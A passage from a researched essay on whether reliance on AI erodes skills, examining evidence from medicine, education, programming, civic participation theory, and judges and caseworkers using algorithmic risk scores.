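Some doctors accept the fall but dispute that it is a loss. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, call it "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors may spend less attention on spotting and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or telling dangerous growths from harmless ones. The letter holds that this becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is missing or wrong, which is also Bainbridge's point. But reallocation ought to bring gains elsewhere, and the Polish figures show no obvious ones. Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas, the growths that matter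 most, per examination before exposure to AI and 0.063 after. In a published reply, three of the Polish study's researchers say their work was meant to generate hypotheses and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is genuine. One of the three, Yuichi Mori, also co-authored the Norwegian study.

### Beginners who practised with AI

The evidence for never-skilling is stronger, because researchers can randomise beginners more easily than veterans. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a classroom experiment in which students did better in practice and worse on the test. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in maths sessions that ended with an exam without AI. The researchers randomly assigned classes to use a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, a tutor built on the same model, or only their books and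 notes.

Practice scores were 48 percent higher with the plain chatbot than without AI, and 127 percent higher with the tutor. On the exam, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had AI, while the tutor group did about as well as the latter. These percentages are relative to the average score of the students without AI, not marks out of 100. The students with the plain chatbot also didn't notice that they had learned less.

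Because the experiment assigned tools to classes at random, it supports more firmly what Liu and colleagues could only suggest, that the kind of help matters. It doesn't isolate the reason. The tutor gave hints and withheld answers, but the researchers had also supplied it with correct solutions and teachers' advice about common mistakes, so its help was probably more accurate too. The tutor improved practice performance by 127 percent but brought no gain on the exam, so the main advantage of the better tool was that it avoided harm. A later section returns to tutoring designs as a remedy.

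Programmers show a similar pattern. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a Python library they didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant. All then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind the library and on reading and fixing code that used it. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The AI group finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

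Developers who asked the assistant to explain things learned more than those who handed over the whole task. But they chose their own approach, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers in the fractions experiment. The developers could also already program. They failed to acquire a new skill, and nobody tested whether their existing skills had declined.

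Two randomised experiments in quite different settings suggest that AI can hinder people from learning a new skill. In both, the AI did the work during the only period in which people could have learned to do it themselves, whereas the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study already had the skill and were observed on days when the software was off. Cash and colleagues treat learning a skill and keeping one alike, and expect that handing a task over entirely will both hinder learning and cause existing skills to decay. They base the expectation about decay on the Polish study and on the older principle that using a skill protects it against forgetting. The principle is sound, but the study is weak evidence that AI already causes skills to decay.

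### Surveys, correlations and brain recordings

Three other studies appear constantly in articles about AI and thinking, and each tells us less about lost skill than the experiments do.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab, is probably the most informative of them because it assigned people at random. Fifty-four participants wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools while electrodes on their scalps recorded their brain activity. According to *A Narrow Review of the Research on AI’s Negative Impacts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and most of them couldn't accurately quote from their own essays.

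Both findings are unsurprising, since people who aren't composing sentences should show less of the brain activity that goes with composing them and will remember fewer of them. Neither finding means that these people have become worse at writing. To test that, the researchers had to take ChatGPT away, which they did in a last session. Only 18 people attended, and some of them were given ChatGPT after writing without it. Liu and colleagues list the study among those limited by small samples. In a published comment, Stankovic and colleagues also questioned its analysis of the brain recordings and found inconsistencies in how it reported its results.

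*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) surveyed 666 people in Britain. Those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, and the statistics were consistent with cognitive offloading as the link between the two. The outcome is relevant here, but the survey took place at a single time, so it can't show whether AI use weakened people's thinking or weaker thinkers used AI more. Age and education also affect both how much people use AI and how they score, which makes the link harder to interpret.

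The survey of 319 office workers by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon, is the weakest of the three as evidence of lost skill. The workers described 936 uses of generative AI and rated how much critical thinking they had done. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. This is useful evidence about passivity because it concerns real jobs, but nobody tested what the workers could do without AI. People are also poor judges of how hard they have thought, and a lower rating may just mean that the task had become easier.

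### How deep the damage could go, and how long it might last

If AI weakened memory or attention in general, people would do worse at everything, including politics. Cash and colleagues think such a general decline is unlikely because training seldom improves these abilities much. Where training does help, people seem to use their mental resources more efficiently without gaining much more of them.

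Even so, an ability that is hard to raise by practice could still be easy to lower by neglect. Muscles, for instance, weaken much faster during a few weeks of bed rest than exercise builds them up. Cash and colleagues also note an exception, since years of schooling are associated with modest gains in basic abilities. If schooling can raise these abilities, AI that does much of a child's schoolwork might hold them back. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) is more pessimistic, and suggests that habitual offloading may deplete cognitive reserve, the mind's capacity to keep working well despite ageing or damage. This is still a hypothesis about decades of use, and chatbots have been widely used for less than four years.

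Evidence on how particular skills change over the long term is also limited. The randomised experiments with AI lasted from 15 minutes to a few lessons. The two colonoscopy studies lasted months or years, but had no randomised comparison of skill before and after. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui, in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework still remembered less of it at a later test. This is evidence that the gap in learning can last, but it concerns facts the students never properly learned, not a skill they had lost.

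Recovery matters just as much. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after the assistant was removed, so they don't know whether the effect lasted even a few hours. If it didn't, people would lose only a little each time they switched to unaided work. Psychologists have some grounds for optimism about older skills, because people usually relearn what they once knew well faster than they first learned it. Cash and colleagues leave open whether a short refresher course would restore skills after years of AI use. Never-skilling is worse in this respect, because a refresher course can't restore a skill the person never learned.

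The remaining gap is in civic tasks, which no one in these studies practised with an assistant for a year and then had to do alone. Even the reading questions about bus lanes and library fines supplied both texts and four answers to choose from. A resident whose council is about to vote on bus lanes has to find out that the vote is happening, work out who has an interest in it, and decide how much a slower drive to work should count against a faster bus.

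## Why might lost practice weaken citizenship, and why might it not?

An old argument in political theory holds that people learn to judge matters such as a bus lane by helping to decide them. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that most people's work gave them no reason to think beyond their own needs, and that public duties did. He believed that Englishmen who served on juries or held parish offices had a much wider range of ideas than men who had only kept accounts or sold goods over a counter. He valued the moral lesson even more. A juror has to weigh interests other than his own, usually beside people with more practice at it. Mill called this a "school of public spirit" and expected people who never attended it to see their neighbours only as rivals.

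He feared "too low a standard of political intelligence" in the electorate (Essential Scholars, 2023) and hoped that taking part would raise it.

In *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970), the political theorist Carole Pateman built a general theory on the work of Mill, Rousseau and Cole. She argued that taking part develops the qualities it requires, so people get better at it with practice. They also gain political efficacy, the feeling that their actions can influence politics. She considered the workplace the most important training ground, because people spend so much of their lives there and learn to manage shared affairs through its business.

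Pateman's loop could also work in reverse. If machines take over some of the practice, people become less able and less confident, and then take part even less. Extending laboratory findings of skill loss to civic life in this way is an inference. Pateman wrote about what people gain when they start taking part, and someone who learned to chair a meeting at thirty may still do it well at sixty after a long break.

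### Where people get their practice

To explain why Americans of higher socioeconomic status (SES) take part in politics more, Brady, Verba and Schlozman (1995) proposed in *Beyond SES* that political activity requires three resources: time, money and civic skills, meaning the ability to communicate and organise. Adults keep developing these skills in non-political settings such as jobs, associations, churches and synagogues. The three resources had powerful effects on overall political activity. Voting, giving time and giving money each required a different mix of them, so losing one skill need not reduce every kind of participation.

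The same researchers' book *Voice and Equality* drew on a survey of 15,000 people. *The Role of Civic Skills in Fostering Civic Engagement* (Kirlin, 2003) lists the skills they counted as civic: good English and vocabulary, writing letters, going to meetings, joining in decisions, planning or chairing a meeting, and giving a speech or presentation. These skills predicted political participation better than people's job rank, membership of organisations, religious attendance or free time. People got by far the most practice at work, but this practice rose steeply with family income. Practice in churches was not systematically related to income, although a later study by Schwadel found that income mattered within individual congregations.

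This is good evidence that practice and participation go together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other. People who volunteer to give presentations at work might speak at a council meeting anyway. To deal with this, Brady and colleagues used two-stage least squares, which estimates the effect of skills through other characteristics that influence them. The method works only if those characteristics affect political activity only through skills, which survey data cannot fully confirm. The survey also recorded whether people had done these things, not how well.

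Office workers now use AI assistants to write letters, meeting notes and presentations. If people draft fewer of these themselves, the workplace will provide less civic practice, and better-paid employees will lose the most because they had the most practice. This is conjecture, since the survey took place three decades before chatbots.

The resource model also gives a reason for optimism. In that model, skills matter because they let people put their time and money to use, and a tool may do this equally well. A resident who writes poorly can ask an assistant for a clear letter to a councillor, and so take part in something that used to favour the educated. Kirlin points out that writing such a letter also requires knowing the issue and whom to contact, but an assistant can often supply that too. If Brady and colleagues are right about why skills matter, losing them does little harm as long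 as the tool is available. But if Mill is right, the resident still misses what they would have learned by writing the letter themselves.

### Juries and paid ballots

Researchers find it hard to test whether taking part educates people, because most of those who take part choose to. The Jury Expert recounts that Pateman and another political scientist, Jane Mansbridge, doubted that anyone could design a suitable test. Jury service solves part of the problem because courts summon people whether they like it or not, and official records show whether they voted in later years.

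Gastil, Deess and Weiser (2002), in *Civic Awakening in the Jury Room*, compared jurors in Thurston County, Washington, who had reached a verdict with jurors who had failed to agree or had never begun deliberating. Jurors have little control over events such as a defendant pleading guilty mid-trial, so the two groups were probably more alike than volunteers and non-volunteers would be. Those who had reached a verdict were more likely to vote in later elections, even after the researchers controlled for how often they had voted before. The University of Washington's *Satisfying jury service can lead to voting, Gastil believes* (2003) gives the increase as 10 percent.

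In a later, larger test, *Jury Service and Electoral Participation*, Gastil, Deess and colleagues (2008) matched court records to voting records from several parts of the United States and found that deliberating on a criminal jury raised turnout among people who had seldom voted. Democratic Audit's *People who serve on juries are more likely to involve themselves* adds that former jurors reported following the news more and discussing community issues more often with friends and neighbours, though these changes are self-reported.

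The jury studies are the best support for Mill's thesis, but they measured turnout, which reflects people's willingness to take part and not whether former jurors chose candidates more wisely. They also measured the effect of adding an unusual and intense experience, so we can't infer from them what happens to people who lose an ordinary one.

Voting by itself seems to teach much less. Milner, Loewen and Hicks recruited students who could vote for the first time in the 2007 Quebec election and offered them $25 to complete two tests of civic knowledge. About half, chosen at random, would get the money only if they also voted. The Wilson Quarterly (2009) reports no statistical difference in knowledge between the groups, no sign that either group discussed politics more, and only slight evidence that students who had to vote followed the news more closely.

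The experiment was small, with 121 students according to Loewen's blog post *Compulsory Voting and Voter Knowledge* (2008). With about 60 in each group, the researchers would probably have missed any gain smaller than half the typical spread in scores. But other research mostly agrees with the result. The University of Chicago Center for Effective Government finds little evidence that compulsory voting makes people more informed or engaged. *(Un)Informed Voting* (Miles and Mullinix, 2021) describes the conclusions of studies comparing places with and without compulsory voting as mixed.

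The contrast probably arises because a juror hears evidence, has to give reasons to eleven other people, and in most American criminal trials can block a verdict alone, while a student who votes for $25 does none of this. If deliberating is what educates people, voters who get a chatbot's help with the ballot paper lose little, because they were learning little from filling it in. A voter like Adam Johnson, who talked to ChatGPT when he might have talked to a friend, could lose more.

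### What one vote is worth

The economist Anthony Downs gave the standard explanation of why voters learn so little in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Becoming informed costs time, and a single vote almost never decides an election, so voters who think only of their own gain have good reason to remain ignorant. This is called rational ignorance. The cost-of-checking rule gives the same answer once it includes the chance that the vote matters:

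**chance that the vote decides × chance that checking corrects the vote × loss from the wrong winner > cost of checking**

Suppose a city has 200,000 residents, one vote has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding who becomes mayor, and the wrong mayor would cost each resident $1,000. A voter has a chatbot's summary of the candidates, and checking it has a 5 percent chance of turning a mistaken vote into a correct one. Checking is then worth a twentieth of a cent to the voter, compared with $50 if the voter alone chose the mayor.

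The result changes if the voter cares about everyone in the city equally. The wrong mayor costs residents $200 million in total, so the check is worth $100, which easily justifies spending ten minutes on it. A larger electorate makes each vote less likely to be decisive, but the outcome also affects more people. Whether a voter has reason to check the chatbot therefore depends heavily on public spirit, which Mill thought people learned from public duties.

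Many voters must have some of this spirit, or another motive such as duty or enjoyment, because by Downs's reasoning hardly anyone would bother to vote. His theory does explain why people might like summaries that save them effort but rarely check them. A chatbot makes it easier to learn about the candidates, but it does not make a single vote any more likely to matter.

### Five arguments about machines

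The philosopher Shannon Vallor applied the idea of deskilling to morality in a 2015 article. She argues that people acquire moral skill, such as noticing what another person needs and responding well, through long practice in real situations. Technology can take over those situations, for example when a robot looks after an ageing parent. Unless people find the practice elsewhere, fewer of them will acquire the skill. Vallor also accepts that technology could help people develop moral skills. Ferdman, who draws on her work, adds that people learn to value a skill while acquiring it from others. Those who reach only a shallow level don't come to want a deeper one, and a whole society can lose interest in the skill this way.

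The philosopher John Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that public decisions are legitimate only if the people they bind can take part in them and understand them. Government by algorithm, or "algocracy", limits both, even when the decisions are good. Danaher considers resisting algocracy and finding ways to accommodate it, and doubts that either would succeed without sacrificing other things people value.

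In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019), the political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that people govern themselves only if they can, on reflection, accept the laws they must obey as at least reasonable. She objects to "blind deference", where people have to accept decisions they cannot examine or contest, and on these grounds she criticises proposals to leave decisions to experts or randomly chosen panels. Other scholars have extended her critique to algorithms, which can require the same deference with even fewer reasons provided. Part of their argument is that automation can take away civic practice. For example, if sensors report every broken street light, residents lose one of their few occasions to deal with a public office.

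Someone who sees democracy as a way to collect preferences might not mind people losing civic practice, since software could collect those preferences more accurately. *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, a critique of Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders that Schneier reproduced on his website, objects that people form their preferences in the process of governing. A resident may not know how much a slower drive matters to her until she hears from a neighbour who depends on the bus.

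Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people have leverage, even where their votes count for little, because states need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and companies need them as workers and customers. If AI does the work, fights the wars and produces the taxable income, governments and companies will have less reason to serve people. A strike will then achieve little, however skilled its organisers, if the employer doesn't need the workers back.

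Andrew Sorota makes the argument closest to deskilling in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*. He thinks that representative democracy has already taught people to defer to officials and experts between elections, and that AI makes deferring even easier. He expects people who let machines decide everyday matters to struggle to take back control when the stakes are high. He compares them to Soviet citizens who, he says, had lost familiarity with deliberation by the time Mikhail Gorbachev opened up public debate in 1985. The comparison is weak, because censorship and fear could have kept people quiet without destroying any skill, and by 1989 hundreds of thousands of Soviet miners were on strike.

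| Argument | Does it require people to lose a skill? | Premise with some evidence | Premise that is conjecture or a moral claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallor, moral deskilling | Yes | Beginners learn less when a machine does the task | Moral judgement depends on practice in the same way as maths or programming |
| Danaher, rule by algorithm | No | Governments have used software whose decisions people could not follow or challenge | Decisions are legitimate only if those affected can understand them and take part (a moral claim) |
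| Lafont's critique, extended to algorithms | No | The same as for Danaher | Fewer dealings with public offices weaken civic habits |
| Kulveit and colleagues, states and markets | No | Workers have won concessions by withholding labour that employers needed | AI will replace most of what states and companies need from people |
| Sorota, habits of deference | Yes | People open fewer links when Google shows an AI summary, as a Pew study found | Deferring on small matters makes people defer on large ones |

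Three of these arguments could be sound even if nobody lost a skill, so they don't support the claim about deskilling. The other two depend on practice in one area affecting ability in another. Evidence for that is scarce, and Cash and colleagues doubt that offloading erodes basic mental abilities, which counts against it.

### Reasons to doubt the argument

People have long worried about losing abilities. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, which Ferdman cites, Socrates warns that people who trust in writing will stop using their memory. He may have been right about memory, but writing also let citizens compare laws and arguments across generations, and few people would now call it a loss for public life. Critics of today's fears often say that earlier worries about calculators were exaggerated. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University observes that every landmark in computing has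 set off the same anguished debate about democracy between romantics and sceptics.

This history is a reason to expect less harm than alarmed accounts suggest, though the romantics have been disappointed too. The parallel is imperfect, because an assistant can supply the judgement itself, whereas a written page or a calculator does not recommend a candidate. Some worries about civic practice have also had a basis. Sorota cites Robert Putnam's *Bowling Alone* (2000) on the decline of American unions and civic clubs, although AI cannot have started that decline, which began long before chatbots.

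People have always relied on the judgements of other people too. Voters follow party labels, union recommendations, newspapers and the friend who keeps up with the council, which lets them choose reasonably well with little knowledge. Someone who spends an hour less comparing candidates can spend it at a tenants' meeting. Ferdman accepts part of this objection. She thinks losing a particular skill, such as basket-weaving or coding, may be harmless because it frees time for other skills, and she worries only about core capacities such as reasoning and forming relationships. Her distinction is difficult to apply because people can exercise their reasoning only by doing particular things, such as comparing candidates. Nobody knows how many of these tasks a person can hand over before their reasoning suffers.

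Dividing labour among people has one advantage over dividing it with a machine. A friend who follows the council gets better at it because others ask her questions. If they all ask a chatbot instead, she may lose her reason to keep up.

Delegation is also how modern democracies work. Mill himself concluded that government had to be representative, because in any community larger than a small town most people can handle only minor parts of public business. Lafont accepts deference as long as people can still examine and contest the result, and the political theorist Robert Goodin replied to her that even blind deference is a matter of degree. Most voters couldn't check a finance ministry's forecast, yet they don't consider every budget illegitimate, which is a problem for Danaher's demand that people understand the decisions that bind them. In one respect an assistant is easier to hold to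 account than a politician, since a dissatisfied user can easily switch to another, but a benefit claimant can't switch to another agency's software. The comparison with ordinary delegation is therefore a much better defence of tools that citizens choose than of systems that institutions impose on them.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that many citizens had little practice to lose. Pateman reports that surveys in most Western countries after the Second World War found a general lack of interest in politics. For citizens who never compared candidates, a chatbot's summary is probably an improvement. The philosopher Jason Brennan, whose views The American Prospect disputes, even opposes efforts to raise turnout, because non-voters know less than voters. On his view, some passivity might do no harm.

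Pateman thought that institutions, including workplaces where people had no say, were part of the cause of political apathy. If apathy were natural, as some theorists assumed, it should be about equally common in every part of society, but surveys found more of it among people of lower social and economic status. If she was right, low political knowledge before AI shows what a lack of practice can do, and is no reason to think that losing more practice would be harmless.

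The average voter may also be the wrong person to study, because associations depend on the few members who write the letters, set the agendas and chair the meetings. If five people run a tenants' association of 200 households and an assistant takes over the letters and agendas, those five may manage very well, but no sixth person learns the work by helping them. A survey of all 200 households would find no change in civic skills, yet the association could still collapse when the five move away.

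## How do officials judge cases when software recommends the decision?

Judges setting bail and caseworkers assessing families weigh evidence about other people every working day. Most citizens lack this civic practice, so officials have more judgement to lose than the average voter, and the people they judge are also harmed if it declines. Some automated decision systems, such as Australia's Robodebt scheme (covered in a later section), leave officials almost nothing to decide. Where software recommends and an official decides, researchers can observe what the official does with the recommendation.

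### From a score to a decision

In American bail hearings, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the arrested person can go home until the case is resolved, and on what conditions. In some courts the judge receives the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses the person's age and criminal record to produce separate scores for the risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a violent crime. A second formula combines these scores with local considerations, such as how much risk the county tolerates, and recommends either a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, or cash bail. The judge may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

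In Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, the recommendations that judges received changed while the predictions behind them stayed the same. Albright, an economist, used this change to show that recommendations affect bail decisions independently of the predictions. An institution can therefore change what its officials decide without telling them anything new about the person in front of them. It can also make it harder for them to reject a recommendation, for instance by requiring a supervisor's approval.

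Officials can misuse a recommendation in two ways. One is automation bias, in which they rely too heavily on the software. The other is selective adherence, in which they follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype they already hold. Suppose software flags 100 families in each of two ethnic groups as possible fraudsters, and 30 flags in each group are mistaken. An official who cannot tell which flags are mistaken, and who acts on 90 percent of them in one group and 60 percent in the other, will wrongly investigate 27 families in the first group and 18 in the second. The software made the same number of mistakes in each group, so the disparity comes from the official, but it does not show in the official's overall agreement rate of 75 percent.

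### Three Dutch experiments

The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both failures in the Netherlands. In their first study, 605 participants judged teachers using a prediction of the teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

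This null result shows that participants gave the algorithm no more authority than they gave the expert, but they may have deferred too much to both, which this comparison couldn't detect.

The second study, with 904 participants, reproduced the null result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective adherence was no stronger for the algorithm's advice than for the expert's, but replacing the expert with software did not remove the participants' prejudice.

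The third study repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which broke shortly before the study, had made civil servants alert to biased algorithms. That is plausible, but the experiment can't test it because it had no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal. Civil servants may simply judge files more evenly than the general public, or may be more careful not to show prejudice in a survey. All three studies also used imaginary teachers, so no real job was at stake, and participants had no backlog of other files.

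### The childcare benefits scandal

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or demanded back money they were entitled to. Many of them had a migrant background, and some were told to repay tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee called it an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. An algorithm was only partly responsible for the scandal, though people often describe it as the cause.

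From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for checking, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 to be unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the reviewing officials received no explanation of why the scores were high. They therefore had no particular claim to verify.

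The tax authority's reading of the law, not the model, determined how much parents had to repay. Under that reading, parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs lost the whole benefit, so a gap of a few hundred euros in the paperwork could lead to a demand for many thousands. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

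Officials did much of the damage without the model. An anti-fraud team investigated whole childminding agencies and often stopped parents' benefits because it suspected the agency they used. Staff labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from repaying in manageable instalments. The Data Protection Authority also found that staff had used nationality in their own searches for organised fraud.

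If the tax authority had picked applications by lottery, it would have spread the checks more fairly, but a parent with a missing receipt would still have owed everything. The scandal is therefore weak evidence that software erodes officials' judgement. The rules left officials little discretion, and some used what they had badly without any software. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see the scandal as an illustration of selective adherence. To confirm that, we would need to know whether reviewers upheld high scores more often for foreign parents than for Dutch parents with similar files.

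### Judges and pretrial scores

Real decisions by American judges provide better evidence, and it mostly shows judges relying on their own judgment. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, the legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Judges changed how they set bail at first, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and judges then drifted back to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased. The scores made less difference the longer judges had them, which is the reverse of what automation complacency would predict.

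Officials who return to habit and ignore most recommendations may be thinking independently, but they may also be ignoring good advice for no particular reason. A federal judge examining bail in Harris County, Texas, found that local judges departed from the pretrial service's release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time. *Judging Risk*, an article in the California Law Review, recounts that an appeals court agreed the county's bail system was unconstitutional, in part because individual decisions were arbitrary in practice.

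*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that could isolate the score's influence. Clerks calculated the PSA for every arrested person but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family and record. In 1,891 cases, giving the judge the score had little overall effect on decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards.

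The recommendations had a modest influence that the average doesn't show. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations. The two differed in 30.1 percent of cases where the judge had not seen the recommendation and 24.5 percent of cases where the judge had. The table breaks down their counts by what the formula recommended.

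| Formula's recommendation | Judge imposed cash bail without seeing it | Judge imposed cash bail after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |
| All cases | 25.2% (238 of 943) | 25.6% (243 of 948) |

Lenient recommendations made the judge more lenient and harsh ones made the judge harsher, and the two effects cancelled out. The judge still rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail.

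Whether the judge was right to do so is hard to establish, because nobody can observe whether a person who had to post cash bail would have returned to court on a signature alone. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to measure the change in the judge's error rate without knowing the error rate itself. An error here is either a signature bond for someone who then misses court, or cash bail for someone who would have turned up. The second kind is invisible, but it equals everyone who would have turned up, minus those who got a signature bond and did turn up. Random assignment makes the first of these quantities the same, on average, with and without the score, so it drops out of the comparison:

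**change in error rate = change in (share given a signature bond who missed court − share given a signature bond who turned up)**

Imai and colleagues' figures are enough to calculate how the score changed the judge's error rate. In the 943 cases without the score, 218 people with signature bonds missed court and 487 did not. In the 948 cases with it, the numbers were 221 and 484. The error rate was therefore 0.8 percentage points higher with the score. For new crimes, the same calculation gives a rate 1.7 points lower. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. But the margin of error with this simple method is about 7 points either way, so the trial could have missed a useful improvement or a real harm.

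The formula on its own tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. The judge therefore had good reason to reject so many of its recommendations. The trial is weak evidence of how judges would treat a system that is nearly always right.

Interviews suggest how judges reach this independence. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), eight judges thought aloud while deciding cases with the PSA. They paid more attention to the details of each defendant than to the scores, and some doubted the scores' accuracy in some types of cases, such as domestic violence. The judges also said they sometimes deferred to the recommendation, and one had been told during training to follow it so that researchers could evaluate the system. If other courts gave similar instructions, some of the agreement that studies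 measure comes from judges doing what their employer told them to do, not from trust in the software.

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) notes that a score that misrepresents someone's risk can undermine the legitimacy of the official who uses it. A judge may therefore disregard a score that would be hard to defend in open court, while a clerk processing files in private has less reason to worry about this. The Dane County judge also had information from the hearing. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a similar trial in four Utah counties, where judges made the first release decision from paper files without a live hearing. They saw only the charges, a police affidavit, a criminal history search and a PSA score. Because they had less information to weigh against the score, Utah is probably the harder test of judges' independence from it.

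### Staff who overrode a faulty score

The most encouraging evidence comes from an accident involving a tool used by the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The tool, introduced in August 2016, summarised hundreds of items of administrative data as a score from 1 to 20 for each report of possible abuse or neglect. Staff combined the score with what the caller had told them to decide whether the county should investigate. When the score for the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or more, the screen showed "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

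The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong data into the tool, often zeros in place of the real values, so some staff had seen wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. The tool had changed how staff made decisions, but they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

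Staff could spot faulty scores because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so a low score for a family with a long history would have looked odd. Their access to this information limits the finding, as does the fact that most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones and the errors were not assigned at random. De-Arteaga and colleagues also judged the staff against the corrected score, which is only a prediction of what would happen to the child. Staff who agreed with it more than with the faulty score were not necessarily right about the family.

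Many of the hotline staff had presumably also screened calls before the score existed, and so had learned to recognise a worrying call without it. Bainbridge saw the same advantage in the first operators of automated plants. Staff who join the hotline today have never worked without the tool, so they may lack that advantage. Romeo and Conti report from earlier research that experience and confidence in one's own decisions both reduce overreliance on software, although experienced users still sometimes rely on it too much.

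### Do officials use their judgement evenly?

Officials can keep their judgement and still apply it unfairly, though the field evidence on whether they do is conflicting. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite work by Albright, who found that the gap in incarceration between black and white defendants widened after a risk tool was introduced. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode the tool more often for black defendants rated low or moderate risk than for white defendants with the same ratings. The second pattern is consistent with selective adherence, though judges may also have been responding to facts about the cases that the score left out.

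Stevenson, by contrast, found no effect on racial disparities in Kentucky after allowing for different trends between regions. The two findings may be partly compatible, because this adjustment can remove a gap that arises when judges in different places respond differently, though it would not explain unequal overrides by the same judges. In Dane County, Imai and colleagues found no substantial effect on racial differences but some suggestive evidence of an effect on sex. Judges with the score seemed more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men rated as risky. In Allegheny County, the tool did not significantly change racial or socioeconomic disparities.

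De-Arteaga and colleagues describe another example of selectivity, from a study of Maryland sentencing recommendations that people had prepared incorrectly. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were too lenient but discount those that were too harsh. As in the second Dutch experiment, this selectivity is not peculiar to software, since the errors were human.

The studies suggest that officials with access to other information usually keep using their own judgement when software recommends a decision, though the recommendations do influence them. It is unclear whether they apply that judgement evenly, and prejudice in how people use advice seems to be much older than algorithms.

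### Language models and the missing test

All of this evidence concerns scores and simple recommendations, and language-model assistants may affect officials differently. A score leaves the official to work out the reasons for a decision, while an assistant can summarise the file, propose the outcome and draft the reasons. In Allegheny County, caseworkers protected families because they saw details that revealed mistakes, and a caseworker who relies on an assistant's summary may never see those details.

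Government trials have often measured something other than the quality of officials' decisions. In the UK government's trial of Microsoft's Copilot in late 2024, about 20,000 civil servants used the assistant and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. That figure doesn't show whether their decisions improved or got worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model on the Dane County cases as a replacement for the judge, not as an adviser, and it classified cases worse than the judge did. The model dates from 2024 at the latest, so this result is a poor guide to current systems.

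Almost none of these studies tested officials after the software was taken away. The Dutch experiments measured a few judgements on paper. Stevenson observed judges who still received scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues observed staff who still had the tool. Overriding a faulty score shows that officials can judge with the software in front of them, but it doesn't test whether they can judge without it.

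The Dane County trial came closest, because the judge decided roughly every other case without the score. But all of those cases took place during the trial, so they can't show whether the judge's unaided decisions were better or worse than before the PSA arrived. A court could find out by withholding the recommendation in randomly chosen cases years after it introduces a tool, then comparing those decisions with ones made before the tool. To detect never-skilling, it would also need to compare judges who learned the job before the tool with judges appointed afterwards.

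## Do people subject to automated decisions give up or organise?

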